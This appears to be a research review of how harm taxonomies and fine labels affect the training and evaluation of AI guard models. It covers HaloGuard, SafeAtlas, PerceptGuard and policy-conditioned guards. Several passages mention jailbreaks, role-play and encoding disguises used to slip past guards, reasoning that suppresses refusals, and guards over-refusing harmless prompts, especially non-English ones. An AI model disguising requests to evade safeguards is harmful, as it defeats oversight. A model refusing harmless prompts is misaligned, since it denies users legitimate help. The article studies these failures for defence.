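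Pirovano and colleagues couldn't measure redundancy exactly in photographs, so they also built an artificial dataset of points on concentric circles. Neighbouring circles belonged to different coarse classes. When each circle was its own fine class, the fine and coarse boundaries coincided, and fine labels never hurt. The more they mixed fine classes within a circle, the less fine labels helped.

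In small networks, fine labels tended to help when there was little training data relative to the number of parameters, and to hurt when there was a lot. Pirovano and colleagues found this pattern on four image datasets and a tabular dataset about forest types. With little data, many solutions fit the coarse labels, and the intra-class loss steers training towards one that also separates the subclasses. With a lot of data, a small network has trouble fitting the extra boundaries and makes coarse errors even on its training examples.

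These results partly conflict with those of Chen and colleagues, who tried ten ways of dividing CIFAR-10 into two coarse classes and found that fine labels helped in all ten, including the split between animals and vehicles. The difference may come from the networks. Chen and colleagues used one with 18 layers and 11.1 million parameters, while Pirovano and colleagues' regrouping test used one with a single hidden layer of 30 neurons.

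The ten groupings support the idea of boundary redundancy less than the accuracy gains suggest. Fine labels added 0.78 points for animals against vehicles and 2.78 points for a grouping that put planes, cars, cats and deer together, but the first task started from 98.42% accuracy and had less room to improve. Fine labels removed about 49% of the errors in that natural grouping and about 42% in the mixed one, so by this measure the natural grouping benefited slightly more.

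Neither result carries over easily to guard models. Pirovano and colleagues also tested AlexNet, a deeper image network with many more parameters, and found that the trend reversed at very high numbers of parameters per example. They left transformers, the type of network behind language models, for future work. A guard model with 8 billion parameters, trained on the 13,997 examples used for the original Llama Guard, would have more than 500,000 parameters per example, so the trend in small networks can't be used to predict its behavior.

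Weapons requests and fraud requests differ largely in topic, and topic doesn't settle whether a request is harmful. A guard model has more trouble telling a request to make a weapon from a question about how museums preserve one. Labels such as "weapons" and "fraud" don't directly train that distinction, so I expect their boundary redundancy to be fairly high, though a list of categories isn't enough to determine it. Pirovano and colleagues suggest a rough check based on how well a simple linear classifier does on the coarse task. The better it does, the less fine labels tend to add, with a correlation of −0.62 on clothing photographs.

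Pirovano and colleagues also suggest, but haven't tested, multiplying the intra-class loss by a weight between 0 and 1. A developer could then keep some of the signal from the fine labels without letting it dominate.

### Failures hidden in a good average

Fine labels can matter for a small subclass even when they barely change average accuracy. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier that detected collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its overall score was 0.87, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.94 on patients who already had a chest drain, the usual treatment, but only 0.77 on those without one. The untreated patients are the ones in danger, but 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had drains, so the overall score looked good.

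Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification, meaning that a class contains unrecognised subclasses on which a model may perform very differently. The same arithmetic applies to guard models. If a guard catches 95% of ordinary fraud requests but only 20% of forged charity appeals, and the appeals make up 5% of the fraud requests in the test set, its overall recall for fraud is still about 91%.

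One remedy is to label more subclasses in the test set. This can reveal a weak spot without any change to training, but it only works for subclasses that someone has thought of. Reviewing the model's errors can reveal others, which is how a radiologist noticed the missing chest drains. An algorithm can also search for groups of similar examples on which the model does badly.

Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2022), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, developed GEORGE, a method that finds such groups and then trains on them. It starts with an ordinary classifier trained on coarse labels. An algorithm then clusters the training examples of each coarse class according to the classifier's internal features, and the clusters serve as estimated subclasses. Finally, a new classifier learns the coarse task, but training minimises the average loss of whichever cluster is doing worst:

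minimise the maximum over clusters c of (average loss on c).

GEORGE uses subclasses to determine which errors matter most, but the new classifier still outputs only coarse labels.

On Waterbirds, a benchmark where most land birds appear on land and most water birds on water, GEORGE raised accuracy on the worst subclass from 63.3% to 76.2%. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces in which blond men are rare and the task is to identify blond hair, GEORGE raised it from 40.3% to 53.7%. Overall accuracy fell by 1.6 points on Waterbirds and 1.1 on CelebA. With the true subclass labels, the same kind of training reached 89.3% on the worst CelebA subclass, so good human labels improved accuracy there much more than GEORGE's clusters did.

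On skin lesion images, however, neither GEORGE nor the true labels clearly improved performance on the weakest subclasses. Sohoni and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a classifier might do badly on a subclass. The subclass may be rare, in which case giving its errors more weight can help. Or it may be inherently hard because its examples closely resemble the other coarse class, in which case knowing the subclass doesn't solve the problem. Both seem likely for harmful requests. Forged charity appeals may be rare in the training data, and requests about dangerous chemistry may look like legitimate ones.

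Clustering also depends on what the classifier has learned. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that training encourages networks to ignore details that don't matter for the task, even though those details may define the failing group. Existing labels aren't a reliable substitute. According to *Beyond Metadata* (2026), important failures in medical imaging don't always match the information that developers have recorded about patients. A harm taxonomy could have the same problem if, for example, a guard fails mainly on indirect phrasing across all categories.

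### Tests on subclasses absent from training

GEORGE deals with subclasses that are present in the training data, even if unlabelled. *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) tested subclasses that are absent. It grouped the classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into broader ones, then randomly assigned half the subclasses in each group to training and half to testing. A network might learn "dog" from poodles and terriers and then have to recognise a Dalmatian. A comparable test for a guard model would teach it "fraud" from phishing and fake invoices, then show it a romance scam.

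They built four such tasks, with between 13 and 30 coarse classes. The networks' accuracy usually dropped by more than 30 percentage points on the new subclasses. People's accuracy dropped only slightly on a simplified version of the task, even though they didn't know the names of the groups, so the new subclasses visibly belonged with the old ones. Methods meant to make networks more robust raised the share of accuracy retained by at most a few points.

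Part of the problem was that the earlier layers had learned features useful for the new subclasses, but the last layer didn't use them well. When Santurkar and colleagues retrained only the last layer on photographs of those subclasses, accuracy rose substantially, though it still fell short of that of a network trained on them from the start.

BREEDS doesn't compare fine and coarse training labels. *Encoding Hierarchical Information in Neural Networks Helps in Subpopulation Shift* (Mukherjee, Garg and Roy, 2021) comes closer to that comparison by adding labels from other levels of the hierarchy. Its network first predicts a broad group, such as "mammal", and then narrower groups down to the target class. Each level trains only on examples that the network has classified correctly at the levels above. The table gives percentage accuracy on the target classes.

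| Task | Seen subclasses, ordinary training | Seen subclasses, hierarchical training | New subclasses, ordinary training | New subclasses, hierarchical training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17 | 92.30 | 93.17 | 57.02 | 60.53 |
| Non-living-26 | 88.30 | 87.41 | 42.06 | 42.93 |
| Entity-30 | 88.00 | 87.95 | 49.62 | 50.32 |

Hierarchical training improved accuracy on new subclasses by 3.5 points on Living-17 and by less than one point on the other two tasks. The gap between seen and new subclasses remained above 30 points in every case.

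The added labels were coarser than the target classes, so this experiment is not evidence for finer taxonomies. The network never saw the labels of the subclasses. The experiment resembles teaching a guard model that fraud and theft are both financial crimes, not teaching it to tell phishing from fake invoices. Mukherjee and colleagues' argument for their method also relies on coarse labels. They expect a network taught that a fire engine and a racing car are both vehicles to be less likely to overfit to those particular vehicles.

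### Predictions for harmful requests

This work suggests that fine labels should help most with rare subclasses that are already in the taxonomy. If most fraud examples in the training data are blunt requests for scams, a guard model trained on coarse labels can do well by recognising those. Giving a rare subclass, such as forged charity appeals, its own label forces the model to learn what its examples have in common. The benefit should be largest when annotators apply the label consistently and the subclass has enough examples.

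Even then, the label may not be the best remedy. The developer could collect more charity appeals, or give errors on them more weight, as GEORGE does, without training the model to label them. Measuring the label's own contribution requires training on the same messages with and without it.

The prediction for unseen subclasses is weaker. Real features overlap more than those in Hong and colleagues' model, so some of what a guard model learns from listed frauds could carry over to a romance scam. But fine labels mainly reward features that distinguish the listed subclasses from each other. To tell phishing from investment scams, a model can use login pages and promised returns, but a romance scam needn't contain either. All three scams involve deceiving a victim for money, so that feature doesn't help distinguish the first two. Coarser labels reward it more directly, which fits the small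 gains Mukherjee and colleagues found.

I therefore expect fine labels to have a small, possibly negative, effect on unseen subclasses. Unseen categories should benefit even less, because they share fewer features with the listed ones. For unseen categories, the choice between the top label and the sum could matter more than the labels used in training. Tests that leave whole categories out of a guard model's training data can check this if they compare models at the same false positive rate.

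### Assumptions that fail for guard models

The theory differs most clearly from guard models in assuming that training starts from random weights. A guard model is built from a pretrained language model, so it doesn't need fine safety labels to learn concepts such as phishing or blackmail. When Sohoni and colleagues clustered the faces in CelebA using features from a network pretrained on a huge image collection, GEORGE's accuracy on the worst subclass rose from 53.7% to 87.3%, close to what the true subclass labels achieved. On their other datasets, the pretrained features worked less well than the original ones.

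Pretraining also makes networks more robust in general. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) found that pretrained image networks performed unusually well on unfamiliar test data during further training, while networks trained from random weights never did. This advantage peaked and faded towards the end of training. A guard model could similarly lose some of its general knowledge if developers trained it for too long on a fixed list of harms.

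Pretraining labels can be fairly coarse without much loss of robustness. *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (2023) describes an experiment that merged ImageNet's 1,000 classes into broader ones before pretraining. Robustness on later tasks fell only slightly with 232 classes and more noticeably with 17, but pretraining with very coarse labels still beat no pretraining. All this suggests that fine labels have less to add to a guard model than to the networks in the theorems. They could still help the model use features it has already learned, since Santurkar and colleagues showed that a network can have useful features without relying on them.

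Other assumptions also fail, because harm categories overlap, annotators disagree, and people trying to get around a guard deliberately produce hard examples. Some developers already train on such examples, which weakens the argument that coarse labels teach a model only the obvious cues.

A less obvious problem is that a typical harm taxonomy divides only the harmful class. Hong and colleagues assume that both coarse classes have a common feature and well-defined subclasses, and the image experiments also divided both classes. Recipes, tax questions and love poems have nothing in common except that they aren't harmful. With a single "safe" label, the intra-class loss is also zero for every harmless message, so fine labels add no training signal about how harmless messages differ from each other.

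This matters for over-refusal of messages that resemble a particular kind of harm. A developer could also divide the safe messages, with labels such as "harmless question about weapons" and "harmless question about fraud". A model would then have to learn to tell harmful weapons questions from harmless ones, which the coarse decision also requires. That is closer to grouping cats with trucks and dogs with cars, where Pirovano and colleagues found that fine labels helped most consistently.

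## Fine categories as output labels and as a plan for training data

Most guard models built on language models write the verdict first and the category after it. Their training loss has the same two parts as in the previous section, one for the coarse decision and one for the kind of harm:

loss = −ln P(verdict | message) − ln P(category | message, verdict).

Suppose a user asks for a phishing email, and the model assigns a probability of 0.8 to "unsafe" and then 0.5 to "fraud". The verdict adds −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22 to the loss and the category adds −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69, so about three-quarters of the loss comes from predicting the kind of harm.

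Since the category comes after the verdict, it can affect verdicts only during training, through the weights that both share. The gradient of a loss lists how much the loss would change if each weight increased slightly. A small training step of size η on the category loss changes the verdict loss by about

−η × (verdict gradient · category gradient),

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. If both losses fall when the weights move in the same direction, learning the category also improves the verdict. If they pull in opposite directions, it makes the verdict worse, and if they depend on different weights, it does nothing.

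For example, a feature that detects impersonation helps a model both to flag a phishing request and to label it as fraud. A feature that detects banking vocabulary also helps with the fraud label, but it could make the model more likely to flag harmless questions about bank accounts as unsafe. The formula also holds when the two losses come from different messages, so learning to label phishing could improve the verdict on a harm outside the taxonomy, although the loss doesn't directly reward this.

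A developer who wants the category to inform the verdict can reverse the order, so that the model writes "fraud" before "unsafe". The verdict then depends on the category, so a wrong category can cause a wrong verdict.

### Composite labels and separate outputs

Some guard models combine the verdict and the category in a single label. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, describes a guard that classifies user prompts using 75 such labels. The model picks the most probable label, and the system then reduces it to "safe" or "unsafe". The category can also affect the verdict in use, because the harm labels compete with each other and with the safe labels. This can cause the top-label problem from the previous section. Each label also has its own threshold, so a weapons request and a request for medical advice can get different verdicts at the same confidence.

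Astroware doesn't list the 75 labels, but 75 would be the total if each of its 29 policies on harmful subjects had one unsafe and one safe label and each of its 17 policies on harmless subjects had one label. If the developers built the labels that way, the model has to sort harmless messages by topic as well as harmful ones.

*GLiGuard* produces the verdict and the harm categories as separate outputs of one small network. Training adds up the losses of all its tasks, so the categories influence the verdict through shared weights. A fixed rule also changes the verdict from "safe" to "unsafe" whenever the model predicts a harm category. The developers chose this rule because it gave the best average F1 of those they tried. It can only add flags to prompts, so it can't lower recall, but it can raise the false positive rate.

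Category outputs can also have no effect on the verdict. *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains a guard for images and text in two stages. First, the whole model learns to write a safety level and a harm category. The developers then freeze the model and train small additional networks that read its internal state, including one that predicts the category. Training that network changes only its own weights, so the category loss in the second stage cannot affect the verdict.

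### Binary labels against five levels of severity

The largest reported gain from finer labels comes from the same project. Wang and colleagues trained guard models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters and tested them on 11 tasks. Average F1 was between 67.8 and 68.3 with binary labels, and between 77.9 and 78.7 with five safety levels.

The five levels measure how strongly other guard models agree that something is unsafe. For requests and replies, the researchers collected verdicts from Qwen3Guard, which has three possible verdicts, and from two guards with two each. That gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. They checked how often existing datasets labelled examples with each combination as unsafe, then grouped the combinations into an ordered scale:

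| Level | Requests that existing datasets labelled unsafe |
|---|---|
| Safe core | 2.7% |
| Safe-leaning, disputed | 21.1% |
| Boundary, uncertain | 55.8% |
| Unsafe-leaning, disputed | 84.7% |
| Unsafe core | 96.5% |

The ten-point gain may come from the extra training examples as well as the finer labels. The researchers trained the binary version only on "safe core" and "unsafe core" examples, apparently dropping every example in between. The five-level guard therefore also learned from disputed examples, which lie closest to the boundary between safe and unsafe. A cleaner comparison would train the binary version on all the examples, with the five levels merged into two.

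The smaller amount of data probably doesn't explain the gap by itself. When Wang and colleagues trained the full system on different fractions of their 1.5 million examples, the gains levelled off between half the data and all of it. Losing the hardest examples could matter much more than losing a random half.

Even a clean comparison would be weak evidence about harm taxonomies, because severity and type of harm are different kinds of detail. Severity levels run from safe to unsafe, so any boundary between neighbouring levels could serve as the coarse boundary. Learning the levels therefore also trains a classifier on the coarse task, and severity labels should have low boundary redundancy. Labels for type of harm may have high boundary redundancy, because they mostly separate topics.

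Severity levels also make it easier to adapt a guard to policies of different strictness. The final version of the SafeAtlas guard converts its levels into a score from 0 to 100, and the researchers used validation data to set a separate threshold for each task. The threshold was 20 on seven of the 11 tasks, just below 25, the score for "safe-leaning, disputed". On OpenAI's moderation data it was 65. Changing the threshold doesn't teach a guard to recognize harms missing from its training data.

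The project's taxonomy has 15 categories and 55 subcategories, but the guard never outputs the subcategories, which were used only to find images. Language models expanded them into more than 8,480 short descriptions, and the researchers kept images from a pool of over 200 million if they matched a description closely enough. They then gave each image the broader category of its best-matching description. The guard learns to name the 15 categories, and it chose the right one for 76.7% of 3,900 test items that had one. Wang and colleagues don't report a version trained without the category labels, so their results don't show whether learning the categories improved the guard's verdicts.

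### Why scores fall on finer labels

Guard models usually score worse when they have to choose among more labels, but this is weak evidence about whether the labels are useful in training. In *HarmThoughts*, Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the reasoning that four open-weight models wrote before answering harmful requests. Each of the 56,931 sentences in their dataset has one of 16 labels for its role in the reasoning, such as suppressing a refusal, dividing a harmful task into steps, or suggesting a safer alternative.

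The researchers then merged the 16 labels into six groups, then three, then two. They measured macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, which counts rare and common classes equally. Linear probes (simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activations) scored above 0.85 with two classes and between 0.46 and 0.50 with all 16 labels.

Much of that fall is to be expected. If a probe mistakes one harmful role for another, merging the two turns the error into a correct answer. The classes are also very uneven in size, with 296 sentences that suppress a refusal and 22,310 that supply harmful knowledge, and macro F1 gives both classes the same weight. Even with 16 labels, the right one was among the probes' top five guesses about 97% of the time.

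These scores compare an easy task with a hard one. To test the value of fine labels, someone would have to train one probe on 16 labels and another on two, then compare both on the two-way decision. Kakkar and colleagues found that the fine labels are learnable. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on them reached a macro F1 of 0.64, against 0.56 for the best model without such training. But even a direct comparison of the probes wouldn't settle the value of naming types of harm, because the labels describe what a sentence does. A plan for a scam and a plan for an assault can get the same label.

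### The missing test for types of harm

A developer could answer the question by training the same base model on the same messages once with only safe/unsafe labels, once with a dozen harm categories, and once with a hundred subcategories. The developer would then compare the versions on the same test at the same false positive rate. No published study of a modern guard model appears to have done this, although several come close.

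The closest study is an older one on online comments. *Investigating Bias In Automatic Toxic Comment Detection* (2021) compared networks that learned only whether a comment was toxic with networks that also learned the subtype, using a shared layer for both. In one type of network, an LSTM, the extra labels improved the area under the ROC curve, a measure of how well a classifier ranks toxic comments above harmless ones, by 0.26%. For six of nine identity groups, they also reduced false alarms on comments that mention the group. These gains are small, and the networks lacked the broad pretraining of today's guard models.

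In *Beyond Hate*, Herrmann, Eder and colleagues (2026) took 2,030 memes from a dataset that labeled them only as hateful or not, and added separate labels for incivility (a rude tone) and intolerance (content that attacks groups or pluralism). Two vision-language models trained only on the original label missed harmful memes far more often than they wrongly flagged harmless ones. The miss rate exceeded the false positive rate by 74 percentage points for one model and 54 for the other. Training with the new labels reduced these differences to 42 and 28 points.

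However, the new labels also cover political intolerance and incivility, which the original label largely misses, and 13% of the memes were uncivil without being intolerant. The annotators therefore gave the models new information about what counts as harmful. The better balance between misses and false alarms may also come from flagging more memes, although Herrmann and colleagues report that combining the old and new labels improved overall performance as well.

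A third comparison concerns types of attack. In *Multi2AV-Safety*, Jiang, Miao and colleagues (2026) built PerceptGuard, a guard for requests that combine text, images, audio and video. They added its training objectives one at a time. The last was to identify how a request expresses its harmful aim: directly, through a jailbreak, through small adversarial changes to the input, or through fragments spread over time.

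PerceptGuard doesn't use its prediction of the attack type when it gives a verdict, so any benefit of that objective must come through shared weights. The results with and without it were:

| Measure | Without attack labels | With attack labels |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on 24 sets of requests | 89.01 | 88.98 |
| F1 on 8 sets of replies | 72.56 | 74.83 |
| Recall on Omni-SafetyBench | 99.37 | 99.12 |
| Recall on the researchers' own benchmark | 82.18 | 86.06 |

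The extra labels made almost no difference on ordinary requests, but on the benchmark whose attacks follow the same four types, they raised recall by 13.23 points for adversarial attacks and 5.69 points for jailbreaks. This fits the idea that fine labels mainly improve performance on the distinctions they name. But this is only one experiment, and the improvement on replies is harder to explain this way.

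Two other comparisons involve types of harm but leave the question open. *GLiGuard* was trained on WildGuard's data with category and attack labels added by GPT-4.1. Its average F1 on five sets of prompts was 87.7, against 88.0 for WildGuard, which does not output categories. But WildGuard has more than 20 times as many parameters and a different architecture, so the similar scores don't show whether the labels helped. Ghosh and colleagues trained one model on the categories listed in Aegis 2.0 and another on the expanded taxonomy. Their plot shows which categories each model predicts on WildGuard's test data, but not which model gives better verdicts.

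### Generating examples from written rules

A developer can also use fine categories without asking the model to name them. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a guard that outputs only safe or unsafe. Its developers used 14 harm categories, plus one they don't disclose, to balance the training data. About 80% of the 192,464 unsafe examples had no category label, so the plan covered only part of the data. The labelled examples were very unevenly distributed, with 7,621 for cybercrime and 31 for Nazi propaganda.

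Collecting more examples of a rare harm can be slow, so some developers generate them. The approach comes from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers of 2025. According to *HaloGuard 1.0*, Anthropic wrote a "constitution" that describes restricted and permitted content, had language models generate examples from it, and used the examples to train classifiers for prompts and replies. The company didn't release the classifiers. It used a similar process to revise Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards.

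Astroware's developers applied this idea to many more kinds of harm and released their models in July 2026. Their rules have several layers:

| Layer | Number | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | 46 | Describe what to block and what to allow |
| Categories | 490 | Divide each policy |
| Subcategories | 2,940 | Determine which examples to generate |
| Composite labels | 75 | Serve as the model's training targets |
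| Verdicts | 2 | Decide whether to flag the prompt |

Only some of the 2,940 subcategories are kinds of harm. The 17 policies on harmless subjects, such as cooking and programming, account for 524 of them. The other 2,416 belong to the 29 policies on harmful subjects, each of which also has subcategories for permitted content. In a pilot version of the violence policy, 17 subcategories were harmful and 15 were harmless. If all 29 policies have a similar mix, the taxonomy covers roughly 1,300 kinds of harm.

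### From an arson subcategory to a paired hard negative

Arson is a category within the violence policy, and one of its subcategories concerns accelerants, substances that help a fire spread. *HaloGuard 1.0* shows the full entry for this subcategory. The entry defines the harmful behaviour, then lists "surface cues", words such as "accelerant" that appear in both harmful and legitimate questions. It also lists the legitimate subjects that a guard could most easily mistake for arson, including fire investigation, forensic science and lighting a campfire.

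The entry also specifies how the requests should vary. They can be direct, hypothetical or part of a role-play. They can ask for an overview, steps or technical detail, with the answer written as prose, a list or questions and answers. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations for one subcategory.

A language model then writes a harmful request and a harmless twin in a single step. Both imitate the length and tone of a real user's prompt. The twin keeps the topic and as much of the vocabulary as possible but has one of nine legitimate purposes, such as history, law, journalism or forensics. For the arson example, the twin might be a question about how investigators recognise a deliberately set fire. The instructions require the twin to name real cases, laws or agencies and forbid operational detail.

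A harmless prompt that closely resembles a harmful one is a hard negative, and pairing the two in training makes it harder for the guard to rely on keywords. Suppose "accelerant" appears in 1,000 harmful training prompts and 50 harmless ones. A guard that flags every prompt containing the word is right about 95% of the time. If the word appeared in 1,000 harmless prompts instead of 50, the guard would be right only half the time, so it would have to learn to use something other than the word.

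The developers disguise some prompts further by adding a role-play frame or encoding the text. They add the same disguises to harmless prompts, so that a disguise doesn't indicate whether a prompt is harmful. They put a prompt, its twin and all their variants and translations together in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the model could do well on a test prompt because it was trained on the twin.

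The harmful request gets a policy-level label and its harmless counterpart gets a safe label, so the guard never outputs "accelerant" or "arson". The subcategory only determines which two prompts the model learns from.

An early mistake by the same team shows why harmful and harmless examples need to match. The team at first translated only harmful prompts into other languages, and the model learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm. It rated a Chinese sentence about the nice weather as almost certainly harmful. The team then began translating the matching harmless prompts as well.

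### Does pairing need fine categories?

Astroware gives two main reasons for using so many subcategories. The first is coverage. A language model given only a broad instruction, such as "write harmful requests about violence", tends to produce variations on a few typical requests, while a list of subcategories forces it to cover less obvious ones. This seems right, and the benefit doesn't depend on the guard learning any fine labels.

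The second reason is that fine subcategories may help developers pair harmful requests with harmless counterparts more systematically. "Violence" is too broad to have an obvious harmless counterpart, but a question about accelerants has one. Fine subcategories aren't essential for this, because a developer can also write the counterpart from an individual request. Jiang and colleagues, whose taxonomy has only five harm categories, did this for their benchmark by rewriting each harmful text to remove the harm while keeping the people, objects and context.

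Astroware also acknowledges three risks of a finer taxonomy. Some subcategories may have too few examples, the boundaries between them may be inconsistent, and examples may get the wrong labels.

Generating data reduces the first risk, because the developers can set a target for each subcategory and produce more examples where they are scarce. The full dataset of 1,259,451 prompts averages about 430 per subcategory, but that figure includes translations into 46 languages and disguised versions. Only about 160 of the 430 started out as English prompts. The developers also repeat examples from thin subcategories during training, which gives those examples more weight without adding new information.

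To make boundaries more consistent, each entry lists easily confused subjects, and each policy has a risk tier. For example, policies on chemical weapons allow few exceptions, while those on drugs and fraud allow many. This makes each boundary explicit, but two policies can still conflict on a request that falls under both.

The paper says that binary labels and a language model that checks each example limit label noise. That makes sense for errors between subcategories of the same policy, since the guard is never trained on those labels. The protection is weaker for errors between policies, because the training targets are 75 composite labels. A fraud request filed under privacy still trains the model on the wrong label, even if "unsafe" is correct.

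### HaloGuard's results

*HaloGuard 1.0* reports an average F1 of 90.9 for its 0.8-billion-parameter model and 92.0 for its 4-billion-parameter model on seven benchmarks of user prompts. The best competing model in its comparison, PolyGuard-Qwen, has 7 billion parameters and averaged 87.0. The smaller HaloGuard model had a false positive rate of 4.3% and missed 9.5% of harmful prompts. The paper gives the larger model's false positive rate as 3.5% in one place and 4.7% in another.

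The average hides large differences between benchmarks. The table compares the smaller model's score with the best competing score on each benchmark. It also shows whether the developers used prompts from the benchmark's training set as style examples for their generated prompts.

| Benchmark | HaloGuard 0.8B | Best competitor | Training prompts used for style |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 83.7 | 81.0 | No |
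| Aegis | 86.7 | 91.4 | Yes |
| Aegis 2.0 | 87.9 | 86.8 | Yes |
| ToxicChat | 83.5 | 75.6 | Yes |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100.0 | 100.0 | No |
| HarmBench | 98.7 | 100.0 | No |
| WildGuardTest | 95.9 | 88.9 | Yes |

HaloGuard's two biggest leads are on ToxicChat and WildGuardTest, whose training prompts helped shape its data. Using training prompts this way is normal for a guard, and the developers didn't use any test prompts. But some of the advantage may come from familiarity with how those benchmarks' prompts are written. The original Aegis benchmark is a counterexample, because HaloGuard also used its training prompts, though far fewer of them, and did worse there than its best competitor.

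Results were weaker on multilingual tests. On PolyGuardPrompts, which covers 17 languages, the smaller model had an F1 of 86.1, slightly below PolyGuard-Qwen's 87.1. In another evaluation, on the developers' own data, it missed almost no harmful English prompts but flagged 22.1% of the harmless ones. It flagged 68.5% of harmless prompts in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian languages, which the developers attribute to limited training data for these two groups. Pairing every harmful subcategory with a harmless one evidently didn't prevent over-refusal.

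Astroware reported all these figures and also judged which of the benchmarks' labels were wrong. The developers reviewed 1,420 of their guard's apparent errors against their own policies and decided that 51.5% were errors by the benchmark. In one case, a benchmark had labelled a request for a joke about men as harmful. Correcting these errors raised the smaller model's F1 to 95.3.

Many of the corrections look reasonable, but the corrected score partly measures how well the guard follows Astroware's own policies. The review also covered only cases where the guard's label differed from the benchmark's. If both wrongly labelled a harmless joke as harmful, the guard's label still counted as correct. The paper calls the corrected figures conservative, but these unreviewed errors may make them too favourable.

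### Unlisted harms and competing explanations

None of this tests the guard on harms outside its taxonomy. The seven benchmarks mostly contain familiar kinds of harm, such as violence, hate, fraud and self-harm, and the taxonomy's 29 harmful policies, which include a general catch-all, cover nearly all of them. Astroware's own test set doesn't test this either. The developers split the data by prompt family, so the test prompts are new to the model but cover subjects it saw in training, such as arson.

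The paper describes one kind of content outside the taxonomy: abusive messages that don't ask the model for anything. The guard gives a score near zero to an insult aimed at the chatbot, and the developers consider that correct because the message contains no harmful request. They plan to add categories and training data for such speech later, rather than rely on the 2,940 existing subcategories to cover it.

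It's also unclear which part of the method produced the gains on listed harms. *HaloGuard 1.0* contains no experiment that varies the number of subcategories or removes the harmless twins. The guard also differs from its competitors in its base model, its dataset of more than a million prompts, its separate threshold for each label and its use of training prompts modelled on real ones, any of which could improve F1.

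The effect of the taxonomy is especially hard to separate from the effect of the amount of data, because the developers generate more prompts and more twins for each new subcategory. They could measure the effect of fine categories alone by generating the same number of pairs from the 46 broad policies and training the same base model on them. To measure the effect of pairing, they could keep the subcategories but replace the twins with an equal number of unrelated harmless prompts.

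To test a model on harms its taxonomy doesn't list, the developers would have to remove some subjects from training altogether. Removing only the subcategory on accelerants would make the test too easy, because the taxonomy is so dense that the model would still learn from examples of other kinds of violence and from harmless questions about fire. The developers would have to leave out the whole violence policy, including its harmless prompts, and remove prompts about the same acts from the other policies.

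## Category definitions in the prompt and overfitting to the training policy

A guard model that reads policy text takes two inputs, and its verdict should depend on both:

verdict = f(policy, message).

A bank could add a rule to the guard's prompt against recommending particular shares, and the guard should start flagging requests for such recommendations without new training data. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduces ready-made teen safety policies written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard, a model the company had released five months earlier.

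Ordinary training does little to teach a guard model to use the policy in its prompt. If every training example includes the same policy, the policy doesn't help predict which messages are unsafe, and the model can reach a low training loss by memorising the verdict for each kind of message.

If the category code "S5" always means drugs during training, the model can also learn to write "S5" for drugs without looking the code up in the prompt. *AdaGuard* (2026), a guard for AI agents, is designed to avoid this. Its rules and their codes vary from one input to the next, so the meaning of a code depends on the policy in the prompt.

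### Deleting and reordering rules

Deleting a rule can show whether a guard uses it. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took messages that violated a policy and removed from the policy only the rules that each message broke, so the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a general model, answered "safe" for 64% of the messages, or 82% when it could reason first. DynaGuard-8B, a guard trained to apply written policies, did so for only 36%.

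All of these models relied on the policy to some extent. Without any policy, they all defaulted to "safe" and their F1 fell below 6%. DynaGuard apparently flagged messages only when the prompt included some policy, but it often flagged them even when the relevant rule was missing.

The 64% for Qwen3-4B may overstate how much the model responded to the deletion. Its F1 with the full policy was only 26.9%, so it may already have passed many of these messages before the deletion. Comparing DynaGuard with the reasoning version is fairer because their F1 scores were similar, at 56.6% and 55.1%.

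DynaGuard's accuracy fell from 81.65% to 74.23% when the researchers changed the order of the rules, which shouldn't affect the verdict. The reasoning version of Qwen3-4B stayed between 77% and 78%. The researchers conclude that specialised training eroded DynaGuard's ability to reason about policies. That is plausible, but this isn't a before-and-after comparison, because DynaGuard is twice the size of Qwen3-4B and its developers can't have started from that model.

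### Guard models and general models on a financial policy

In *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training*, Liu, Baldini and colleagues (2026) compared five guard models with general models from the same families. They put each dataset's own policy in the prompt and asked the models to judge the user's message and list the codes of any violated categories.

Two of the datasets, Aegis 2.0 and a 1,204-prompt sample of AILuminate, represent policies used to train the guards. Do-Not-Answer, with 939 prompts, mixes familiar categories, such as illegal activity, with less familiar ones, such as treating a chatbot as a human. The unseen policy comes from FinancialRisk, which has 2,333 test messages in eight categories, including confidential disclosure and financial services misconduct.

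AILuminate and Do-Not-Answer contain only harmful prompts, so the researchers report only recall on them. A model that flags every prompt would get a perfect score on both. Each cell in the table gives the guard's score, then the general model's.

| Guard / general model | Aegis F1 | AILuminate recall | Do-Not-Answer recall | Financial precision | Financial recall | Financial F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
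| Llama-Guard-3-1B / Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.73 / 0.72 | 0.66 / 0.99 | 0.39 / 0.95 | 0.58 / 0.38 | 0.58 / 0.98 | 0.58 / 0.54 |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B / Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.77 / 0.83 | 0.64 / 0.83 | 0.43 / 0.80 | 0.80 / 0.79 | 0.55 / 0.83 | 0.65 / 0.81 |
| ShieldGemma-2B / Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | 0.84 / 0.82 | 0.73 / 0.81 | 0.49 / 0.74 | 1.00 / 0.93 | 0.48 / 0.72 | 0.65 / 0.81 |
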